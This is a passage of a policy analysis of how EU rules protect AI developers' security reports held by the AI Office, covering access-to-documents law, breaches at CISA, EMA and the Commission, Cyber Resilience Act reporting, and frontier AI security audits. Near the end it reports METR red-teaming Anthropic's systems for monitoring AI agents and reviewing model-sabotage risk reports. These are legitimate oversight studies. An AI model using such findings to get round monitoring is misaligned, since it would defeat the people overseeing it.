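Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for a document it holds, including one that a company wrote. Applicants have already used this right to ask the AI Office which researchers helped to draft the Code. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, and no public interest can override that exception. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

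A provider that labels its whole report a trade secret therefore relies on an exception that can be overridden. For example, if a provider's weights were stolen, a newspaper requesting its report could argue that the public needs to know how the theft happened. The public-security exception is safer for passages that would help someone steal a model, and the provider should explain the danger when it submits the document. The Commission must normally consult the company that wrote a document unless it is clear whether the document should be released, but the company has no veto.

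The EU courts have also made it easier to refuse access to some investigation files. In *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that disclosing a state aid file would harm the investigation, without examining every document. It later accepted similar presumptions for merger and cartel files. One reason was that the laws on these investigations already limit who may see the file, and public access would defeat those limits. Since Regulation 2026/1755 contains comparable limits, the courts would probably extend the presumption to fine proceedings against model providers.

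A Model Report that the AI Office holds for routine supervision is a harder case. In 2020, the Court of Justice decided that the European Medicines Agency did not have to presume that a clinical study report from PTC Therapeutics was confidential. The company had not shown specifically how releasing the report would cause harm. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a provider would have to explain how releasing each passage would cause harm. That should be easy for alarm thresholds, but much harder for a statement that the company encrypts its weights.

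Classification would give stronger protection. Under Regulation 1049/2001, documents classified confidential or higher in fields such as public security can be released only with the originator's consent, and only cleared officials may handle requests for them.

### Publishing a decision

If the Commission fined a provider for weak security, it would have to explain what was weak, possibly before the provider had fixed it. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission set a deadline by which the provider must mark any parts of a decision that the provider considers confidential.

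If the Commission disagrees with a confidentiality marking, it must warn the provider and allow a week for objections. If the provider objects, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week after it notifies the provider. That leaves little time to repair a data centre, but enough to ask the EU courts to stop publication. Judges have stopped publication in competition cases, for example for the glassmaker Pilkington in 2013, because a later judgment can't make published information secret again. The Commission could avoid the dispute by publishing the fine and the article infringed immediately, then publishing the technical reasons after the repair.

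### Too much secrecy or too little

Ian Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025), an article on the University of Oxford's law blogs, that Article 78 protects companies too well. He says companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, while authorities must fight for access. He relies on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment of February 2025, in which the Court of Justice refused to let a credit-scoring company's claim of trade secrecy settle what it had to disclose, and required a court or supervisory authority to weigh such claims case by case. Gauci wants regulators to have a presumption in favour of disclosure. Companies would have 30 days to justify a confidentiality claim, after which authorities could automatically examine the material in a secure environment.

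His criticism is weaker for model providers than for AI products in general. He treats "strictly necessary" as a limit on disclosure, but the phrase limits what authorities may request. Article 78 gives a provider no right to refuse a necessary request because the answer is secret, and Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply. Regulation 2026/1755, adopted a year after his article, also lets the Commission set deadlines for justifying confidentiality claims. Those deadlines concern who else may see a document, so a provider can still delay an answer by disputing whether a question is necessary. Gauci's secure environment would help with these disputes, because they are often about handing over a copy.

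Industry makes the opposite complaint, that the promises of confidentiality are too general and nobody verifies them. CCIA Europe raised this objection to the rules for outside experts, and it applies equally to the AI Office. A provider must describe its Security Goal and defences to the AI Office, but no provision requires the AI Office to tell providers which attackers its own archive should withstand.

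Some general rules apply to the AI Office because it is part of the Commission. The *Annual Report 2024* of CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, describes a regulation in force since January 2024 that created a board to monitor the institutions' security. The Council of the EU's text calls for a framework to protect unclassified systems against risks ranging from theft and unauthorised access to fire and flooding. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the institutions' cybersecurity preparedness did not match the threats they faced.

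These rules set a common standard for many EU bodies, most of which hold nothing as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as a guide to stealing frontier models. The Commission appears to have published neither a security standard for the AI Office's store of security documents nor an audit of it. It could publish a security target without helping a thief, as providers can with their Security Goals. An outside auditor could then attest that the store meets the target, for example RAND's security level SL3, without publishing how.

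### What a provider can do after a leak

Article 78 sets no penalty or compensation for a leak by an authority, and it does not require the authority to warn the company concerned. Under general EU law, however, the Commission can discipline an official who leaks, and companies can sue the Union under Article 340 of the Treaty for damage that its institutions cause. A company normally has five years to sue, and it must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it, actual damage and a direct link between the two.

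Claims for compensation against the Commission for breaching confidentiality can succeed. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about its pricing. The Commission later passed on copies that allowed Roche to identify him, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable, but halved the compensation because Adams had not done enough to protect himself.

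An AI provider would find it harder to win. If skilled intruders broke into a reasonably secured archive, the Commission might not have committed a serious breach. The provider would also have to show that the thieves relied on the leaked document, when they could have learned the same facts from an employee.

If a security report were stolen, a prompt warning would help the provider more than compensation, since it could change its keys and alarm thresholds before anyone used the report. EU data-protection law already requires the Commission to warn individuals when a leak of their personal data puts them at high risk. System administrators named in a stolen report might therefore have a right to a warning, but Article 78 gives their employer no such right. Before sending its first report, a provider can ask the AI Office to agree in writing to notify it within a day of any suspected breach.

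## Breaches of regulators' files and the dispute over reporting unpatched vulnerabilities

Providers worried about the security of the AI Office's files can point to past breaches. Intruders have broken into the EU's medicines regulator, the Commission itself and the American agency that collected chemical plants' security plans. The breaches differ in what the intruders reached and how much it would help someone attack the companies concerned.

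### Chemical plants' security plans

Until July 2023, American plants that held dangerous chemicals had to tell the government how they protected them from terrorists. They filed the details through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which also advises the rest of the country on computer security. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the files included:

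- surveys of which chemicals a plant held, in what quantity and in what containers;
- vulnerability assessments, which could give the location of security features;
- site security plans, with the types of barriers, alarms and cybersecurity controls;
- personal details of people who wanted access to restricted areas, for checks against a terrorist watch list.

This archive is among the most similar to what the AI Office might hold. A site security plan does roughly the same job as the security part of a Model Report. The vulnerability assessments went further, because in them plants also analysed their own weaknesses, such as poor training or a lack of resources, which the Code does not ask providers to do.

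In a letter to the plants dated 20 June, CISA (2024) said that on 26 January it had noticed suspicious activity on a remote-login device made by the software company Ivanti. An intruder had installed a webshell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a machine over the web, and used it several times over two days. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* reported that the intruder may have combined several flaws that Ivanti had disclosed earlier that year.

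CISA found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or copied any data. The agency had encrypted all the files, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. CISA still could not rule out that somebody had read the files, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. The caution was reasonable, because investigators rely on surviving records to detect copying, and an intruder who can run commands on a device can often delete its logs.

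The encryption probably prevented a much worse outcome, but only because the intruder got no further. Officials need to read the files, so the system must decrypt them for anyone who logs in properly, and an intruder who took over an official's account could have read everything that official could.

CISA immediately took the system offline, cut it off from the rest of the network and began a forensic investigation. Its notice describes these emergency steps but no lasting change to how it stores such files. The plants got little help. CISA advised them to keep up their security and fix weaknesses through their normal procedures, and it offered identity protection to people whom the plants had submitted for vetting since December 2015. A plant that feared an intruder had read its security plan could change its alarms, but it could not easily move its storage tanks.

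The warning also came late, almost five months after the breach was discovered. According to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*, the June letter was the first official disclosure, although officials had confirmed the breach to journalists as early as March. Until the letter, a plant that had missed the news had no reason to change anything.

The files at risk went back to June 2007. The programme's legal basis had expired in July 2023, so for six months CISA had been keeping security plans that it no longer used to supervise anyone. It may have kept them for a reason, such as hoping that Congress would revive the programme. But it could have moved them to offline storage, where the intruder at the gateway could not have reached them.

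CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it vetted, so it could not warn them itself and had to ask the plants to do so voluntarily. The AI Office can easily avoid this problem by keeping an emergency contact for each provider, stored separately from the provider's files.

### Vaccine documents at the European Medicines Agency

In the second case, the intruders undoubtedly took documents. On 9 December 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that documents about their COVID-19 vaccine had been "unlawfully accessed" on a server of the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which was deciding whether to approve the vaccine (Kemp and Hennop, 2020, *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency*). The companies said that their own systems had not been breached. Moderna, whose vaccine the EMA was also assessing, later said that the intruders had reached its documents too (Mezher,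 2021, *Cyberattack*).

The following month, documents from the breach appeared online. Computer Weekly described screenshots of emails, peer-review information, PDF files and presentations. In its fifth public update, EMA said the leak included confidential emails from November about evaluating vaccines, and that the attackers had altered some of them before publication in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

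These papers concerned how good the vaccines were and would not have helped anyone break into a factory. The case is still relevant to AI providers because the companies' own defences could not protect the copies on the regulator's server. The emails matter too, because a regulator's staff discuss companies' submissions by email even if the submissions themselves are kept in a secure store. An official's frank message about a provider's worst weakness could be more useful to a thief than the provider's careful report. Officials at the AI Office could reduce this risk by referring to weaknesses in emails only by a number that means nothing outside the store.

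The alterations suggest that a stolen file can do harm even if it contains no secrets. Somebody who stole a Model Report could add invented weaknesses and publish it. If the AI Office had kept a cryptographic hash of the original, it could confirm, without releasing the real report, that the published version was not genuine. But the hash would not show which passages had been changed. If the forger mixed true passages with false ones, the provider could not deny the false ones individually without implicitly confirming the rest.

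The public learned of the theft's contents because the thieves wanted publicity. An intelligence service that stole security files from a regulator would probably use them without revealing the theft, so known cases are likely to understate how often such thefts happen. However, neither CISA's account nor EMA's describes an attacker using stolen regulatory files to break into a company. The cases are good evidence that outsiders can reach regulators' files, but much weaker evidence of what happens to the companies afterwards.

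### Intrusions at the Commission in 2026

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which reported three intrusions in 2026. On 30 January, the Commission found traces of an intruder in the system that manages staff mobile phones, according to The Paypers' *European Commission contains cyberattack on mobile infrastructure*. The intruder may have seen names and telephone numbers. The Commission said it had contained the incident and cleaned the system within nine hours, and had found no compromised phones.

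On 24 March the Commission discovered intruders in the cloud servers that host its Europa.eu website. TechRadar's *European Commission confirms platform data breach* reported that the attackers claimed to have 350 gigabytes of data. The Commission said that some data seemed to have been taken but that its internal systems were unaffected.

The November attack reached internal systems. *Хакери атакуваха Еврокомисията с AI, блокираха достъпа до вътрешни системи*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа that relied on Politico, described more than ten days of disruption to the Commission's payslip, leave and medical expense systems, and problems with its translation services. The hackers reportedly used ARTEX, a publicly available AI tool that finds flaws in computer systems. On 23 November, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that personal data of users of the EU Academy, a training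 platform open to outsiders, had leaked, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*. When journalists asked whether the attack was fully under control, he declined to give assurances while the investigation continued.

The breached systems named in these reports held staff records, website data and course registrations, and none of the reports describes the loss of a provider's security file. The three intrusions are also not enough to estimate the risk to the AI Office's store, because the Commission runs many systems and some will be much easier to enter than others. A provider would learn more from knowing what the store shares with the breached systems, such as logins, administrators or network connections.

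The Paypers noted that the Commission handles classified information on separate infrastructure, but this offers providers little reassurance because their reports are unclassified by default. The translation services were also disrupted, although no stolen texts were reported. An official who sends a provider's report for translation creates a second copy outside the store, and the provider can ask the AI Office not to do this.

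The Commission's handling of the EU Academy leak was a poor precedent for providers that hope for a prompt warning. Regnier said the Commission had posted a general message on the website but had not contacted users individually.

### The dispute over unpatched vulnerabilities

EU lawmakers had already faced the archive problem when they wrote the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements, from baby monitors to operating systems. The draft required manufacturers to tell ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours about flaws that attackers were exploiting. Manufacturers often need longer than that to write a patch (a software update that removes the flaw), so ENISA would receive descriptions of flaws that were still unpatched on customers' devices.

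On 3 October 2023, a group of security experts published an open letter asking the EU to reconsider the Cyber Resilience Act's vulnerability disclosure requirements. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces the letter, which was addressed to the responsible commissioner, the Spanish minister of state for digitisation and the Parliament's lead negotiator. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Could be Exploited for Surveillance, Experts Warn* reported 50 signatories, while SC Magazine reported 56, including Vint Cerf of Google and people from the security companies ESET and Rapid7.

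The signatories' main objection was that dozens of government agencies would have access to a constantly updated database of unpatched flaws. Criminals and foreign spies would have a strong reason to break into it, and some of the agencies might use the flaws for their own surveillance. Encryption would not prevent such misuse, because the agencies would be allowed to read the database. The signatories also feared that the rule would discourage researchers from reporting flaws to manufacturers, since a good-faith report could trigger a notification to governments.

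Other critics objected to the content of the notifications. The *Open letter calling on EU lawmakers to not require sharing technical details* supported the aim of getting software companies to patch flaws and report incidents, but objected to sharing descriptions of unpatched flaws. The Open Source Initiative co-signed a letter from the campaign group European Digital Rights and added that the draft violated good practice in open-source projects, where volunteers from many countries often work on a fix together.

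The argument for the duty is that it protects the people who use the product. EU lawmakers explained in the Act's recitals that national teams need an overview of exploited flaws to protect important organisations, and that most digital products are sold throughout the EU, so a flaw exploited in one country threatens the others. A hospital that learns about a flaw can disconnect the affected device before a patch exists. Without a reporting duty, the manufacturer alone decides whether to tell the hospital, and it may stay silent to avoid embarrassment. Supporters can also answer the critics' fears about secrecy, because the duty covers only flaws that at least one attacker is already using.

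That reply is only partly convincing, because a flaw known to one group of attackers may be unknown to hundreds of others, and a leak would reveal it to all of them. But the two sides were partly arguing about different information. A hospital needs to know which product to disconnect, but it doesn't need the technical details that an attacker would use. Authorities can share the product's name and some protective advice without those details, though the name would help attackers work out where to start looking.

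### The compromise

The final Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, kept the 24-hour reporting deadline but requires very little information at that stage. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* and Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describe the reporting steps, which apply to exploited flaws and to severe incidents affecting a product's security.

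| Step | Deadline | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | The EU countries where it knows the product is available; for an incident, whether it suspects a malicious act |
| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | General information about the product, a first assessment, measures taken, steps users can take |
| Final report | For a flaw, 14 days after a fix is available; for an incident, one month after the 72-hour notification | A description of the flaw or incident, its severity and the remedy |

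Much of the protection for reports of flaws comes from their timing. The fullest description is not due until two weeks after users can protect themselves, however long the fix takes, and by then it is far less useful to a thief. Incident reports lack this safeguard, because the final report is due on a fixed date whether or not the manufacturer has repaired the damage.

The reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a quick first assessment, that an attacker is exploiting the flaw. Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, and the recitals exempt flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing. This partly answers the complaint about discouraging researchers. Manufacturers must also warn their users, but according to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the Commission accepts that they may leave out technical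 details that would help attackers. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover.

A manufacturer files its notification on a single online platform run by ENISA. The notification goes to the national incident response team of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. ENISA's *CRA SRP guidance* specifies that the counterparts receive the early warning only after someone at the first team forwards it manually, so that person can consider whether to hold it back.

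### The grounds for delay

The national team may delay forwarding a notification for as long as strictly necessary. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets the conditions. The risks of forwarding must outweigh its benefits, and the team must be unable to control them with the usual markings that restrict who may read a document and what they may do with it. In addition, at least one of the following must apply:

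- the manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other effective protection within 72 hours;
- the notification contains enough information to build an attack, especially one that people with limited skills could carry out;
- the team can give the others enough information to protect their countries while holding back the rest;
- the team learned of the flaw as an intermediary between a researcher and the manufacturer, and they have not yet agreed to disclosure.

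These delays last only as long as the reason for them. If a manufacturer promises a fix within 72 hours and does not deliver it, the team must forward the notification.

A team may also withhold a notification from a particular country if an incident has cast doubt on that country's ability to keep the information confidential, or if there is sufficient reason to believe that the country's team has inadequate capabilities, for example because it relies on outdated software. In the second case, that country's team must provide evidence that it has fixed its shortcomings before it receives the information. If intruders compromise the platform, teams may stop forwarding notifications through it until ENISA reports that it is secure again. Under EU law, an authority's poor security can therefore be a reason not to send it a document.

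ENISA's access is harder to restrict. A manufacturer can ask for a restriction only in the 72-hour notification of an exploited flaw, and only on one of three narrow grounds, such as an imminent high risk from spreading the information. ENISA then learns only that a notification exists, what kind of product and exploit it concerns, and that the manufacturer has invoked security grounds. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's New Guidance Confirms the Disclosure Delay Is for Vulnerabilities Only* (2026), an unofficial guide, pointed out that ticking the box only requests a restriction. The national team decides, and all deadlines still apply in the meantime.

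Suppose a product is on sale in all 27 member states and the manufacturer issues a patch ten days after its 72-hour notification. If the national team that first receives the notification forwards it immediately, 27 national teams and ENISA can read about an unpatched flaw for ten days. If it waits for the patch, only that team and ENISA can. Assuming all the readers are equally secure, waiting cuts the risk of a leak through a careless or compromised reader to roughly a fourteenth, but it leaves the other 26 countries without the details for ten days.

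The calculation leaves out a break-in at the platform. If notifications are stored on ENISA's servers while other teams wait for permission to read them, an intruder who controls the servers could still read them. Delaying access reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, but protecting the central store requires end-to-end encryption.

### The first two months

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, and ENISA opened the platform the same day. Two days earlier, cyberresilienceact.eu had noted that ENISA had not yet published the platform's web address. The guide also found that ENISA had rewritten part of its instructions between 7 and 9 September without changing the date on them. The first version of the platform was in English only and had no automatic connection to companies' systems, so staff had to type notifications into a web form. ENISA upgraded the platform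 on 4 November, and its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* warned users that the documentation was still being updated.

These are ordinary problems for a new government system, though unclear instructions are a nuisance to a company with 24 hours to report. Jones, who advises customers of the security company Tanium, wrote in *Cyber resilience reporting* that the deadline had "passed quietly". Jones complained that the engineers who draft the notification are often also trying to repair the flaw, so paperwork delays the patch. A 24-hour warning with little content should not take long, but the 72-hour notification could.

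After a wave of attacks on refrigeration systems, ENISA, the Commission and other EU bodies reminded manufacturers on 5 November of their duty to report, according to WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026). The reminder does not prove that companies were failing to report. ENISA's platform page doesn't give figures on how many notifications have arrived, how many the national teams have held back or how long patches took, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings protected anyone or how many unpatched flaws the platform holds. Lawmakers expect ENISA to produce a technical report on trends every two years, which could include these figures without naming a product.

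### Applying the lessons to the AI Office

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a provider that sells an app in the EU probably has to report exploited flaws in it to ENISA's platform, as any other manufacturer does. The Act covers incidents that affect a product's security, so it probably would not cover a theft of model weights from the provider's research servers. The AI Office's rules therefore have to address model security separately, and the comparison with the Act suggests that they can set tighter limits on what the AI Office collects.

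The main argument for telling authorities about an unpatched flaw in a product is that its users can then protect themselves. A provider's internal defences usually have no outside users, and only the provider can fix a flaw in them, so giving officials the technical details would not help. The AI Office needs to know that the flaw exists, how serious it is and when the provider will fix it. It can learn the technical details after the repair. Flaws in chips or cloud software that several providers share are an exception, because a warning could help the other providers. The AI Office could alert them without revealing who reported the flaw.

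The Cyber Resilience Act also does not require manufacturers to report flaws that nobody has exploited, and most of the unrepaired weaknesses on a provider's list would be unexploited. If the EU does not collect such lists for products used by millions of people, the AI Office would need a strong reason to collect them from companies whose models it wants to protect from theft. Article 78 of the AI Act, which limits what authorities may request, also supports not collecting them.

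The AI Act does not require the AI Office to store sensitive files separately from one another or from ordinary systems, although separation could be part of the adequate cybersecurity that Article 78 requires. CISA's experience suggests keeping encryption keys where an intruder at the login gateway cannot reach them. Using a different key for each provider's files would go further, because an intruder who obtained one key could read only one company's reports. Officials who compare providers would still need to open several files, so the AI Office could limit this work to a few people using computers with no internet connection.

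The AI Act has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act's grounds for delay. Article 55 sends incident reports to national authorities only "as appropriate", which allows a report on stolen weights to be kept out of a national archive with poor security, but nobody has set conditions for this like those in the delegated regulation. The Code's staged deadlines help with timing. But no rule would pause a provider's duty to deliver its next Model Report to the AI Office if intruders broke into the Office's own store. The Commission could fix this by promising in guidance to accept inspection at the provider's premises instead until the store was secure again.

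The AI Act already requires authorities to delete data they no longer need. This is its clearest overlap with the lessons of the CISA case, but the effect depends on how the AI Office defines need. Suppose the Office's store has a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach each year. A report kept for ten years, the outer limit for fines, would have about a 40 per cent chance of being there during at least one breach. A report deleted after six months would have about a 2.5 per cent chance.

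## Independent security audits of AI developers

The AI Office could keep far fewer sensitive files if somebody it trusted read them on its behalf. In a security audit, outsiders examine a provider's defences in detail and give the regulator a conclusion, so most of the detail never leaves the provider. The conclusion's value depends on what the auditors looked at, what they compared it with and whether they were free to give a bad verdict.

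### How auditors reach a conclusion

Auditors first agree a scope, which lists the systems, sites and dates they will examine. A narrow scope can make an audit misleading. If it covers a provider's main store of weights but not the copies at a cloud company, the auditors may honestly report good security even if those copies are easy to steal.

They also need criteria, a written standard for what passes. For model security, this could be Appendix 4 of the Code, one of RAND's security levels or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Small differences in wording matter. If the criteria require protection against "insiders", the auditors must settle whether that includes the data-centre operator's staff, which could raise the number of people covered from dozens to thousands. Under ISO 27001, a company chooses controls based on its own risk assessment and justifies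 the ones it omits, so a certificate alone does not show which attackers the company considered.

Then the auditors gather evidence. Suppose a provider requires two managers to approve every account that can read the weights. The auditors read the rule, look at the settings that enforce it and check a sample of records. If the provider opened 300 accounts last year and 15 lacked a second approval, a random sample of 45 would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. As with the registry of weights, a sample from the provider's own list misses any account that nobody entered, so the auditors should draw it from the accounts on the servers.

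Interviews reveal practices that the records omit. An auditor might ask three administrators separately how they would move a copy of the weights if the normal system failed on a Sunday night. If one of them mentions a shared emergency password that appears in no policy, the auditor records it as a finding. The auditors then grade their findings by severity, let the provider correct factual errors, and often check the repairs before they sign.

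### Good design and a year of use

Software companies commonly show their customers SOC 2 reports, an American format that accountants produce. There are two types because a provider can design a control well and then neglect it. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

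The AI Office needs evidence both that a developer's security controls are well designed and that they work in practice. If nobody answers alarms at weekends, an auditor who reads only the design will miss it, but a sample of six months of alerts will show it. If the alarm threshold is too high, the alarm may work as intended and still miss a slow theft, which an auditor would not notice by checking only that staff responded to every alert.

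Evidence of how a control works in practice takes time to build up. A provider that installs a new key store a month before releasing a model can supply an auditor's opinion on the store's design with the Model Report, and one on its operation six months later. Some controls, such as the plan for cutting off access during a break-in, may never have been used, so the auditors would have to ask for a drill.

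### What the auditors hand over

A full audit report contains the scope, methods, evidence and every finding. AI Office staff could use it to check the auditors' reasoning, but anyone who stole it would have a list of weaknesses compiled by experts. A summary gives the conclusion and the general kinds of weakness. An auditor's attestation states who did the audit, its scope, criteria and dates, and the auditor's opinion.

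An attestation is useful only if the auditor was free to give an unfavourable one. Financial auditors can approve a company's accounts, approve them with a stated exception, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they couldn't get enough evidence. Security auditors could use the same four verdicts. Naming an exception such as "control of removable drives" would help a thief, so the attestation could identify it only by number, and the auditor could explain it to officials in person.

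### The four levels in "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a system of audits for the leading AI developers. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for such work. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Their four areas of risk are information security (including model theft), deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence.

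They want auditors to judge the company as a whole. They worry most about the "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines one part correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. In their security example, a company protects its public interface well but leaves its training servers and stored weights exposed.

They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own loose estimates.

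| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditors cannot rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several model versions through an API; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals; security documents; incident records; staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
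| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and decisions; internal messages about safety and security; continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

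The AI Office would learn almost nothing about the risk of model theft from an AAL-1 audit. The auditors mostly test a model through an API, while a thief would target the servers that store it. The auditors also largely accept the company's statements without checking them. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the highest level of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers.

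At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can find basic failures of security controls and gaps between policy and practice, as in a competent audit of an ordinary company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and expected it to become feasible by mid-2026.

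At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision and directly verify all important parts of the company's security. A separate oversight body receives their unredacted reports, and a certificate lapses when something important changes. AAL-4 is meant for readers who assume the company is cheating, such as a rival government checking a treaty. Several teams work independently of each other and destructively test hardware samples for tampering. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. They also concede that auditors can rarely be sure they have seen everything, since somebody could carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

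The levels combine access to the company with access to its models, which makes a deep security audit look riskier than it needs to be. Auditors can check who has access to the weights without accessing the weights themselves. A provider could give auditors AAL-3 access to its staff, records and buildings, but almost no access to its models.

### Protecting what the auditors see

Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive items, on the company's premises and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. Auditors could use laptops that the company issues and monitors, or divide the work so that different people see different parts. They could also use a "clean team", as in company takeovers, where its members read a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions those secrets could influence. Contracts would make auditors liable for leaks. If a company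 withheld evidence without a good reason, the auditors should count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

Auditors who divide the work can miss weaknesses that involve more than one of their areas. If one auditor studies the rules for visitors and another studies the door locks, neither may notice that a visitor's badge opens the server room. A lead auditor can combine their findings, but then at least one person knows everything the auditors learned.

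Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried an evaluation inside secure enclaves, isolated areas of a chip that shield each side's data from the other, but only with small systems that were not in real use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. This suits security audits poorly because the auditors would depend, as METR and Redwood did with the July transcripts, on a summary they couldn't check, possibly from a model under investigation.

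### What developers have disclosed

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had the same access as ordinary customers. These evaluators ran one-off tests of models under confidential contracts and rarely looked at how the company itself worked. No audit had yet fully met the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

AI developers commission their most conventional security audits to reassure business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Customers can usually read the SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement, but the public learns little more than that it exists. These audits apply published criteria, and a Type 2 report covers how security controls operated over a period, but they concentrate on the services that hold customers' data. Before relying on one, the AI Office should check whether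 its scope includes the research servers where unreleased weights are stored.

Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 came closer to requiring an audit of how the company guards its weights. To meet its ASL-3 security standard, the company had to plan audits that used sampling to check that controls worked and included independent tests by expert red-teamers. It also had to report the findings to its management. The Future of Life Institute judged that the policy set out high-level outcomes rather than measurable protocols, which would make compliance hard to audit.

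METR publicly reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The notice shows that an outsider got through defences that Anthropic's own staff had built, without giving a thief much useful detail. The systems tested guard more against misbehaving agents than against human spies.

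METR also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In an early review, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) read the unredacted report and published an assessment of the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

OpenAI's outside reviewers have mostly tested its models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Nine outside organisations tested GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute, and none had continuous access for more than three weeks before the release. One of them, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), tested the model's ability to attack networks, not the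 security of OpenAI's own network.

Google DeepMind paid outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them, and its own staff wrote up the results. xAI also said it had commissioned tests but did not name the testers. The institute found no mention of external evaluations by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The AI Office can learn from these tests how dangerous a stolen model would be, but not how hard it would be to steal.

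### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for giving external evaluators longer and deeper access. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack, because the behaviour arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

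On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to such "embedded evaluators", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

The companies first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic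 can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need approval to publish.

METR used this access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely stated its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as the AI Office would have to trust an auditor's attestation. Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help rival developers, but that would not justify withholding the same passages from a regulator with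 a duty of secrecy.

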